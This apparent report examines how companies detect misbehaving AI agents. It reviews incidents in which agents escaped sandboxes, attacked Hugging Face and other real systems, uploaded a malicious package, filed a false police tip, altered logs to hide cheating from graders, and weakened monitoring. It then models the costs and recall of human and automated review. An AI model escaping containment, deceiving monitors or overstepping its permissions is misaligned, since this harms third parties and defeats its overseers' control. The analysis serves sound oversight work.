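Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said its own AI was integral to detecting it, according to Scientific American. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

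The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. This suggested that both companies were looking at the same event. Without the attack on OpenAI's systems, the discovery might have taken longer or come from Hugging Face.

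The first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server was at 04:38 on 11 July, so OpenAI took about nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. After the alert, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which shows that a slow response can put the monitor at risk.

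The agents also sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't detect their cheating. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors received.

People reading a daily sample of transcripts would have had little chance of opening one particular run that attacked Hugging Face. But the problem with the message board kept recurring after agents began posting there on 12 May. If 1% of runs used the board, which is only an assumption, people who read 50 transcripts a day would have had a 97% chance of opening at least one of those runs within a week.

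They could have improved their chances by reading runs on tasks that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to use the board. A company that samples its agents' work could therefore reserve part of the sample for long runs on tasks that may be impossible.

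Finding the board sooner might not have prevented the attack. One team had seen it in May and responders knew about it in June, yet the evaluation continued. A log reader's report would have needed to reach someone who understood why agents shouldn't be exchanging messages and had the authority to stop them.

### What the replay adds

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its newer monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to intervene.

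The result is a reconstruction by the company that built the monitors, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation. By then, the engineers also knew what kind of attack to look for. Monitors need to do well on known incidents, but doing so is weaker evidence of how they would handle an attack that nobody has seen before.

The 30 minutes in the replay probably began with a later escape than the first. OpenAI's timeline has agents reaching the internet on 8 July, more than three days before the first leak from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after they reached it would have come about 76 hours before the breach, rather than just over 30 hours. On the night of 9 July, an agent gained control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and then got past the network controls. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the alert would have come roughly two days after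 agents first got back online.

The replay tests whether the monitors would have raised an alert, but not whether people would have acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and correctly identified its source, but let the run continue. OpenAI's newer 30-minute limit for resolving alerts may matter as much as the new monitors, because it makes stopping the run the default when nobody is sure.

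OpenAI also tested other safeguards on the incident. In early experiments, the automatic reviewer it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Before a tool call that needs extra permissions runs, this reviewer checks it and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI had the technology before the attack but wasn't using it on the evaluations where the agents had the fewest restrictions.

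### A breach that OpenAI caught live

During a training run in September, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

This delay of up to 18 minutes is better evidence than the replay because the event was live and someone responded while the training run was still going. OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days while it strengthened its safeguards and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

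The case is a single success that OpenAI reported about itself, and it can't show how many other escapes the monitors missed.

A daily review would have been much too slow to interrupt this run, even if the readers had happened to select it.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations in July. It eventually found four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude then attacked real systems belonging to other organisations.

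Before the discovery of evaluation runs that had attacked real systems, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Either the sample left out the attacking runs, which would be a failure of coverage, or the software reviewed them and failed to recognise the problem.

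Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents, involving six runs in total.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting files for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to examine, so even a perfect reviewer of the selected transcripts would have missed the incident.

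Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other work. The search had two stages:

| Stage | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 481 million | Search for signs of internet access, such as public addresses |
| Second | 9.2 million | Claude reviews the transcripts that the first stage flagged |

The first stage reduced the number of transcripts by 98%. The full search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of recall. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The designers also knew about these four beforehand, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding new ones.

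False alarms are also a problem at this scale. If the second stage wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it received, it would produce about 9,200 false findings.

A random human sample would almost certainly have missed the attacks. The first search covered 141,000 transcripts, of which six were from the three incidents. Reading a 1% sample, or 1,410 transcripts, would have given reviewers about a 6% chance of finding one of the six. The four incidents involved seven runs among the 481 million, so a 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including one. That sample would contain 4.8 million transcripts and take 400,000 hours to read at five minutes each. Five minutes would also be too short to judge any of the seven runs properly, since each contained about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

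Choosing carefully which runs to read would have helped much more than reading more of them. The attacks were rare, but the configuration error that made them possible could affect many runs of the same exercise. If someone had read one complete run from each new evaluation and checked whether any connection reached a public address, they might have found the open connection before an agent misused it. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, which is a more direct way to find the same error.

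### When a monitor accepts the agent's explanation

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

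| Safeguard tested | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse, as used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

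The last monitor checked for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In the Mythos 5 transcript, it treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true and concluded that the actions caused no real harm. The monitor had the transcript but misjudged it, so running the same monitor on every transcript would not have prevented the mistake.

The live monitors may have done better because their task was simpler. Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Either can be grounds to stop a run, regardless of the agent's assumptions about its surroundings. These results come from Anthropic's reconstructions of its own incidents, so they don't establish how often any of the monitors would catch a new incident.

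People made a similar mistake at first. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had kept referring to a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that it should have been more careful about inferring Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

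An Anthropic experiment suggests a way to reduce this kind of error. Researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call without anything that came before it, and these instances were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. A company could therefore run one monitor given the agent's reasoning and another given only the tool calls and their outputs, then investigate if either raised an alert. For the retailer, the second monitor could detect that a payment had gone to the wrong person even if the agent had explained convincingly why the payment was correct. The retailer would still need the first monitor to catch reasoning that openly reveals a bad intention.

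Human reviewers can also reject a monitor's correct findings. Anthropic found that reviewers of its training environments had sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and people had to decide every flagged case. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These flags concerned the design of training tasks rather than agents' actions in the world, but people who check alerts about agents could make the same mistake.

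### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set up an automated process in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a form for information about the murder, and the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, as Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports.

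The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to a passage from Anthropic's 9 October report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor that checked the run only against this list might have passed it, but anyone who read the text would recognise that the model had invented evidence.

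The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department also requires a person to review all tips, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the date the tip was discovered but not the method. It leaves open whether a monitor, a routine review or a later search found the tip, and whether anything had examined the transcript before then. Anthropic stopped the process after the discovery and added a validation step for future tests. It has also built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour automatically.

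A daily sample of 1% would probably have missed this run. If the agent regularly submitted forms to strangers' websites, reviewers would have had a better chance of noticing that it did so. A rule that listed every submitted form would have been better still, because someone could have read the submissions without searching through the runs in which the agent only looked at a page.

Outsiders may notice an agent's misbehaviour before its developer does. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a wiki that OpenAI's agents could edit by requesting a web address, even though OpenAI had blocked the usual way of posting. The wiki's moderator restored its front page nine times. He and, later, four researchers who searched for such sites found the activity without any automated alert. A company whose agents can affect strangers should give them an easy way to report problems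 and be able to match each report to a specific agent run.

### How long detection took

Each delay below is the time from the event until someone responsible learned of it, unless the table says otherwise. The table covers cases where both dates are known at least approximately, and all the delays are based on the companies' accounts.

| Event | How it came to light | Delay | Main failure | Kind of evidence |
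|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions of OpenAI's coding agents, by March | Monitor reviewed the finished session | Up to 30 minutes from the end of the session to the review | Later testing found gaps in coverage | OpenAI's description of routine operation |
| Agents used a message board and reached the internet, 26 May | An internal team saw them at around the same time | At least 40 days before incident leaders understood the board's significance | Judgement and escalation | OpenAI's timeline |
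| Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, 26 June | Investigation after the server failed on 4 July | About 9 days | Judgement, after an alert on 27 June | OpenAI's timeline |
| First leak from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | Investigation of a separate alert | About 9 days for OpenAI | Coverage, after earlier errors of judgement | OpenAI's timeline |
| The same attack, replayed with newer monitors | Automated alert | About 30 minutes from the sandbox escape to the alert | None in the replay | Reconstruction by OpenAI |
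| Model reached the internet during training, September | Automated alert | Up to 18 minutes until a person began review | None in detection | OpenAI's account of a live event |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target, January | Anthropic found missing transcripts while preparing files for METR | About 7 months | Coverage in the July search; unclear before that | Anthropic's account |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September | 72 days | Unclear | Anthropic's account, as given by the police |

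## Using human samples to check the monitor

People who read only a monitor's alerts can measure its precision but not its recall, because they never see the problem runs it missed. In the invented figures at the start, the monitor had 20% precision and 80% recall. If an engineer raised the threshold until it flagged only ten runs, all with real problems, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%, but staff who saw only the alerts would think the monitor had improved.

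### Estimating what the monitor missed

The remedy is for people to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the retailer tries a new monitor on 10,000 stored runs. The monitor flags 300, and readers confirm a problem in 30 of them. They then read 485 transcripts, a random 5% of the other 9,700 runs, and find one more problem.

Each of the 485 transcripts stands for 20 runs, so the estimate is 20 missed problem runs, and

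recall ≈ 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%

A single finding is weak evidence, however. The 95% interval for one problem in 485 transcripts is about 0.005% to 1.14%, or 0.5 to 111 missed runs among the 9,700. The readers found one, so the true number is at least 1. Recall could therefore be from about 21% to 97%.

If the readers had found nothing, a manager could have claimed only that recall was probably above 33%, not that it was 100%. By the rule of three, 485 clean transcripts are consistent with up to about 60 missed runs.

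Narrowing the interval takes a lot of reading. If the retailer used 100,000 runs and every count grew tenfold, the readers would find ten problems in 4,850 transcripts, and the interval for recall would be about 45% to 76%. At five minutes per transcript, the reading would take about 400 hours.

The retailer's readers already open 30 random transcripts a day. If the monitor flags 3% of runs, about 29 of those 30 will be unflagged, so the readers will have read 485 unflagged transcripts in 17 days without any extra work. The agent will have completed 85,000 runs by then, and each unflagged transcript they read will represent 170 runs instead of 20. The interval for recall would be about as wide as before, because its width depends mainly on how many missed problems the readers find.

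These figures assume that the readers notice every problem. If they notice only 70% of the problems in unflagged transcripts but judge every alert correctly, the estimated number of missed runs rises from 20 to about 29, and recall falls to 51%.

Dubois and colleagues recommend including unflagged transcripts that scored close to the threshold. These help an engineer decide whether to lower it, and the retailer can weight them as it does its riskier groups. But a monitor may give a very low score to a fault it doesn't recognise, so most of the sample should come from the other unflagged runs.

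### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI uses a similar check between the first two layers of its monitoring. NDTV Profit reports that the model-based reviewer receives what the activation probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they clear. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

A model reads this sample first, and people see a case only if the later layers raise an alert. If the probes missed 100 problem runs, about five would be in the sample, and a reviewer with 90% recall would flag four or five of those. This check compares the probes with the reviewer, so it won't reveal a kind of fault that neither detects, and both layers will appear to work well.

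The retailer could copy this design by having its automated reviewer read 5% of the runs that its fixed rules clear. The reviewer can read far more transcripts than two employees can, but people would still need to read some of the transcripts it clears. Verheyden (2026) argues in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, an article for the monitoring platform Langfuse, that a team reading only flagged traces sees only what it has already told the system to look for. The article offers no measurements, but the argument applies to any monitor with written criteria.

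### Keeping a test set apart

Random samples contain few problems, so they are a slow way to measure recall. A labelled test set can contain many more. If the retailer collects 100 transcripts with known problems and the monitor flags 90, the 95% interval for recall is about 82% to 95%. That interval applies only to problems like those in the set.

The retailer needs separate sets of transcripts for tuning the monitor and testing it. If an engineer keeps adjusting the prompt until the monitor gets every tuning transcript right, the changes may do little to improve its performance on new ones. Dubois and colleagues warn against this kind of overfitting, but their own example reused the same transcripts. They checked their refusal classifier against labelled transcripts, rewrote one definition, and then checked the classifier against those transcripts again. The second check can show whether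 the new definition fixed the errors they had seen, but not how well it works on new transcripts.

Transcripts with the same cause should stay in the same set. If one faulty template produced 20 wrong refusals and the engineer put 10 in each set, the test would be too easy.

For rare faults, Dubois and colleagues suggest creating synthetic examples or having people label what a broader monitor finds. The second approach produces realistic cases but omits any the broader monitor misses. They used a quarter of their data for validation and say the right sample size is an open question.

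Precision on a test set can be misleading because test sets usually contain a much larger share of problems than real traffic. Sheahan built a test set from real conversations and people's deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and made problem behaviour more common in it than in normal use. The monitor that was right in almost half its alerts about wrong refunds would reach 99% precision on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs.

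A company also has to test its monitor again after changing the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the conversations and answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped only 16.8% of the time with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. Faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers, who checked them by hand, don't appear to have checked every one.

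The retailer could run a similar test when it extends its returns period from 14 to 30 days. It would give the reviewer 20 transcripts in which the agent refused a return after three weeks, first with the old policy and then with the new one. The reviewer should approve all 20 refusals the first time and reject them all the second. If it doesn't, changing the policy in its prompt wasn't enough.

Whoever builds the monitor should write down these choices. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for using language models as judges, includes questions about whether the test set has difficult cases, whether the developers changed the criteria after tuning, and why they stopped. It also includes a question about what the criteria miss, which the retailer could answer from its random sample.

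### Planted cases, complaints and old incidents

A test set checks whether the monitor flags the right runs, but an alert also has to reach someone who responds. The retailer can test the whole process by planting a harmless case. For example, an engineer could create a fake customer, have a script send the customer's invented address to a mailbox the retailer owns, and feed the resulting log into the monitor with the day's real runs. The engineer then records whether the monitor flagged the run, when the duty manager opened the alert and what the manager did. The retailer should tell staff that it runs such tests, keep a separate list of the tests and leave them out of its error rates.

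Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which repeatedly change a task to find conditions under which another model misbehaves. OpenAI says the failures these agents provoke help it test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such behaviour.

Results from provoked failures may not carry over to real work. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (reasoning about what a test is measuring) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite. A scripted transcript avoids this problem because the agent has no decision to make, but it may be tidier than a real run.

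Complaints are useful because customers don't know what the monitor looks for. If customers report 20 faults in a month, staff confirm them all, and the monitor had flagged 12, its recall for faults that customers report is about 60%. This figure doesn't cover faults that customers have no reason to report, and staff reports have the same limitation. Besides the cases that employees reported, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents found issues that would otherwise have gone undetected, according to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*. This doesn't show how many issues both the employees and the monitor missed.

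Some users show that something is wrong without reporting it. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. These conversations are worth sampling, but they can't replace a random sample. If they made up 5% of all conversations and were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would account for only about a tenth of all violations.

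Whenever the retailer changes the monitor, it should also replay old incidents, including the double refund in run 3117 and the leaked address. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its newer monitors, and they raised an alert. If the retailer's monitor misses a replayed incident, the change has broken something.

### When readers disagree or change their minds

Most of these checks depend on human labels, and one wrong label can change the results a lot. In the example with 485 transcripts, a single finding lowered the estimated recall from 100% to 60%. A second reader should judge that transcript without seeing the first reader's verdict, and a third should decide if the two disagree. The second reader should also receive some transcripts that the first reader cleared. If the retailer rechecks only the problems, it will remove false findings but never discover missed ones, and the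 monitor will look better than it is.

Readers can also change their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, developers grading language model outputs quickly revised their criteria, partly because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The researchers compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes. Readers whose standards change may likewise need to regrade earlier work.

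Suppose the retailer's readers at first flag every run in which the agent asks for an order number twice. After six weeks they have seen this so often that they stop flagging it. The monitor still flags these runs, so its precision appears to fall even though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

A new model or prompt can start the process again, because it produces different outputs. Shankar and colleagues considered whether criteria might settle if people graded for longer, but they couldn't tell from their study.

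*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions whether such changes are always improvements. It compared criteria that experts and lay users wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs. Some themes became less common in the second round, possibly because the examples had narrowed people's attention. The paper suggests that people were updating their beliefs in response to evidence, but it also raises the possibility that they were overfitting to the particular outputs they saw. It treats this as less of a concern for lay users, who may need to see outputs to know what they want, than for experts who had already drawn up criteria from their own knowledge.

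Reading transcripts may show the retailer's reviewers a real gap, such as a policy that never mentioned split refunds. It may also lead them to overfit to the sample, for example by no longer checking for urgent medical needs because none of the last 200 customers had one. The retailer should have an expert write the essential criteria before anyone reads transcripts, and require a reason before anyone removes a criterion.

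To measure drift, the readers could regrade the same 40 old transcripts every two months without seeing their earlier labels. If they flagged 8 in January and 13 in March, their standard has probably become stricter. Kappa wouldn't reveal this if both readers had changed in the same way. When the retailer adopts a new standard, it should record the date of the change and relabel its test set. Otherwise it will be judging the monitor by criteria that its readers no longer use.

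### From a finding to a new rule

Suppose the one missed problem in the 485 transcripts is that the agent told a customer a dishwasher part was out of stock after searching for the wrong model number. After a second reader confirms the fault, an engineer adds a question to the automated reviewer's prompt: "Did the agent search for the model number that the customer gave?"

The engineer tries the question on the tuning set, which now includes the original transcript, and then on separate test cases. The test cases should include harmless lookalikes, such as a customer who corrects her own mistake about the model number. The engineer also runs the question on last month's logs to see how many alerts it would add each day. For the next week, the reviewer records its answers without alerting anyone, and staff check a sample of them. If the results are good, the engineer switches on the alerts.

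OpenAI described a similar cycle in July 2026. It had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it observed behaviour that its existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for posting them to GitHub, a public code site. The model got around its sandbox and posted them to GitHub, according to OpenAI. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes the company's account of these steps.

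This cycle makes a monitor better at finding faults that people already know about, but over time it can also narrow people's attention to those faults. As the test set fills with known faults, the monitor's score rises, and a manager may decide that the random sample is no longer worth the effort. Verheyden argues that when an agent builds datasets from its own labels, the quality of those datasets stops improving once monitoring stops improving.

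The retailer should therefore keep reviewing a random sample even when it turns up few problems, and record how many of those problems no existing rule covers. If the monitor catches 95% of the test cases but half the problems in the random sample are of a new kind, the 95% is a poor estimate of the monitor's recall on real traffic.

### Checking that the monitor is running

An accurate monitor is useless if it has stopped running or never receives the logs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had weakened its monitoring.

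The first safeguard is a coverage list, which names every place where the agent works and compares the number of runs started with the number that the monitor scored. The count of started runs should come from another system, because a faulty monitor may also count wrongly. An invented list for one day might look like this:

| Where the agent works | Runs started | Source of that count | Runs scored |
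|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | 3,900 | Web server | 3,900 |
| Email | 1,050 | Mail server | 1,050 |
| Trial of telephone orders | 50 | Telephone provider | 0 |

Total coverage is 99%, but nobody is monitoring the telephone trial. The retailer should require an entry on the coverage list before it gives the agent a new tool or channel. It needs a similar list for searches of old logs, since Anthropic's July search missed an incident by leaving out a batch of transcripts. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. A coverage list would identify the settings it did not monitor.

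The second safeguard is an alarm that goes off when the monitor stops raising alerts. If the monitor normally raises 40 alerts a day at an even rate, it raises about 6.7 in four hours. The chance of none in a given four-hour period is e^−6.7, or about one in 800, so the software should notify an engineer when this happens. This period should be longer at night, when there are fewer customers. For alerts that normally occur once a month, a gap is almost no evidence of a fault, and the retailer has to rely on planted cases. The alarm should run separately from the monitor so that one failure can't stop both.

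The third safeguard is write-once storage for the logs. The gateway between the agent and its tools should write the records, using an account that the agent can't access. The same restriction should apply to the monitor's settings and the list of people who receive its alerts.

The retailer can also make changes to old records detectable by linking them. For each new record, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes:

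hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Here H is the hash function, and hₜ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute the hashes, so the retailer should copy the latest hash to a separate system every hour. The hashes can't reveal an action that the gateway never recorded, but the payment ledger might.

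## What each approach costs and when to use it

The retailer's readers spend about five minutes reading each transcript, but they also check the ledger, fill in the form and report what they find, so ten minutes is a safer estimate. If a reader costs $60 an hour, each transcript costs $10 to review. Reviewing 50 a day costs $500, and reviewing all 5,000 would cost $50,000.

An automated reviewer is much cheaper per run. Suppose a transcript, together with the retailer's policy and questions, is 50,000 tokens long, and the model costs $2 per million input tokens. Each run then costs 10 cents to review, so reviewing all 5,000 daily runs costs $500, the same as 50 human readings.

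However, people still have to check the alerts. If the automated reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound runs, it produces about 50 false alerts a day, which take a little over eight hours to check, the same as reading the whole sample. If it also catches 90% of the 50 runs that contain a problem, people have another 45 real alerts to check.

The table also assumes that the reviewer writes 1,000 tokens per run at $10 per million, and that an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 120 hours building the system and four hours a week maintaining it. The engineer's time comes to about $90 a day over the first year.

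| Daily cost | People read 50 runs | Software reads all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sample | $500 | |
| Model input | | $500 |
| Model output | | $50 |
| Engineering | | $90 |
| Checking false alerts | | $500 |
| Checking real alerts | | $450 |
| Total | $500 | $1,590 |

The automated reviewer costs three times as much in total as human readers but finds far more problems. If readers notice 70% of the problems in a random sample, they find about one every three days, at a cost of $1,430 each. The automated reviewer finds 45 a day at about $35 each. If a leaked address occurs in one run out of 10,000, finding one costs about $143,000 with human readers and $2,500 with the automated reviewer.

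The automated reviewer would be cheaper per problem found even if it caught only 2% of cases. But it may never find a fault that its criteria don't cover, however much it scans.

Spending $1,430 to recover a $45 refund loses money, so reading the sample is worthwhile only if the resulting fixes save more than the reading costs. For example, if the readers draw all 50 transcripts at random, they take 29 days on average to find the repeated action that affects five runs a day. By then the retailer has spent $14,500 on reading. If each repeat costs $45, fixing the fault saves $225 a day and recovers that money in about 64 days.

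The retailer should replace these assumptions with its own figures. Its forms already record when a reader opens and finishes each transcript, so a week of forms will give a good estimate of reading time. In the *AgentRx* study, annotators needed 20 minutes to mark the failures in a retail transcript. At that speed, reviewing the sample and the alerts would cost twice as much. Longer transcripts would also raise the cost of the software. The coding transcripts in *TRAIL* averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and at that length the input cost of reviewing 5,000 runs would rise from $500 to at least $6,000.

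### Published figures for monitoring overhead

Developers usually express the extra computation that monitoring requires as a percentage of the computation needed to run the model. A common figure, "over 20%", comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an overhead of 23.7%.

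That figure is now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system. The paper gives most of the savings as ratios, so the two middle percentages in the table are rough conversions.

| Version | How it works | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Separate classifiers check the request and the answer | 23% |
| Single classifier | One model reads the answer together with the request | About 35% |
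| Two stages | A small model screens everything, and a larger one checks the 10% it flags | About 6% |
| Two stages with probes | A probe screens everything, and a second probe and a model check what it flags | About 1% |

The 1% figure comes from Srikumar and Nguyen and fits the more than fortyfold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report between the second version and the last. Using less compute doesn't seem to have made the filters much easier to defeat. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the two-stage version and two in 226,000 against the single classifier, which uses more compute. These rates are almost the same, but with so few cases, the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

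Looking for dangerous chemistry in a conversation is a narrower task than deciding whether an agent refunded the right order. OpenAI estimated 20% for its August system, which monitored agents during training. This is close to Anthropic's figure but unrelated to it, and is probably a better guide for a developer that wants to watch agents closely.

The retailer can't use probes on a rented model, but it can copy the two-stage design. Anthropic's first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second-stage model. If a similar model read all 5,000 runs and passed 10% to the larger model, the input cost would fall from $500 to about $217 a day. The first stage should have a low threshold for flagging runs, as OpenAI's probes do.

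### The cost of keeping logs

Storing text costs little. At roughly four characters per token, a transcript of 50,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes, and the retailer produces one gigabyte a day. At an assumed price of three cents per gigabyte per month, six months of logs would cost about $5.50 a month to store. Some instrumentation saves the whole prompt again at every call to the model, which could increase the volume tenfold and raise the cost to $55 a month. A platform that indexes logs for searching may charge much more, so the retailer should ask for a quote based on its own volume.

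Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractical to store and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call, but they give no prices. They recommend that companies record less detail, as network engineers do when they log one packet in every thousand, and monitor high-risk agents more closely.

On these assumptions, the retailer would save very little by following the first part of that advice, and it would lose the tool calls that show where the money went. The advice makes more sense for a company with five million runs a day, which would pay between $5,500 and $55,000 a month for the same six months of storage. It could keep every payment, message and deletion but discard routine reasoning sooner.

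### The dispute over sampling

Some vendors now argue that companies should stop sampling because software can score every run. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, an article for the monitoring company Splunk, Lacey claims that a 10% sample "will almost never land on the run that matters". Splunk sells small models for scoring agents, which Lacey says cost roughly 97% less than frontier models.

A random 10% sample of runs will miss a one-off event nine times out of ten, but it is more likely to include a recurring fault. If the agent repeats an action in five runs a day, the sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs on any given day.

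Lacey also argues that a 10% sample is too noisy to show whether a new prompt has made the agent worse. Suppose the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. In a sample of 500 runs, the expected number of errors rises from five to ten, but even at the old rate, ten or more errors would occur by chance on about 3% of days. The manager might need several days to be sure. With all 5,000 runs scored, errors would rise from about 50 to 100, which would be obvious on the first day. Full coverage is better here, as long as the scores are accurate.

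The 97% saving is the vendor's figure, and it applies only to the scoring. It would cut the retailer's model cost from $550 to about $17 a day, but the total cost would fall by only a third because people would still have to check the alerts. Lacey gives no false-alarm rate, but if the cheaper model wrongly flagged just over 2% of sound runs instead of 1%, the extra alerts would cancel out the saving.

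The article also mentions an unnamed firm that ran up a $500 million bill in one month because it hadn't limited usage. A spending limit would have prevented that without any model reading a transcript.

Verheyden argues that people should keep reading sampled traces because nobody can predict everything an agent will do. She wants agents to take over most of the other work of improving an AI product. Her employer, Langfuse, has a commercial interest, since it provides tools for both reading traces and automating their review.

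Lacey wants software to read every run, and Verheyden wants people to read some of them. A company can do both, and based on the cost model, a retailer of this size can probably afford to.

The main disagreement is over whether people should read runs that the software has passed. *Monitor AI Agent Quality at Scale with Automated QA*, a guide from the customer service software company Fin, recommends scoring every conversation. It concedes that automation can't yet replace manual review, but says the best programmes send people only the failures and ambiguous cases. It also recommends a random sample to check overall quality, but the software scores that sample too, so nobody has to read a conversation that passes.

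The agent refuses 40 valid returns a day because nobody updated its prompt. If the automated reviewer's criteria are equally out of date, it passes all 40 refusals. Under Fin's arrangement, the retailer would probably learn of the problem from complaints. People who read 30 random transcripts a day and notice 70% of problems would find one of these refusals in about a week, provided they know the new policy.

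Fin points out that an agent with a gap in its knowledge gives the same wrong answer to every customer who asks. This is a good argument for automated monitoring, but it also supports human sampling, because a small sample can find repeated errors.

Some research supports having people read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise checking transcripts that a monitor didn't flag, and METR estimated that about 6% of the runs its searches had cleared contained misconduct. But reading a sample finds only faults that recur often enough. If a fault occurs in 0.01% of runs, the retailer's readers would take more than nine months on average to come across it, even if they drew all 50 transcripts at random. An automated reviewer with an "other" category can also find new kinds of fault, and customers can report them.

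The retailer could test the value of its sample by recording how it first learned of each new type of fault. If the readers found four out of ten new types first over six months, the sample is worth their time. If they never found one first, the retailer could read fewer transcripts, though it would still need to read some to measure what the monitor misses.

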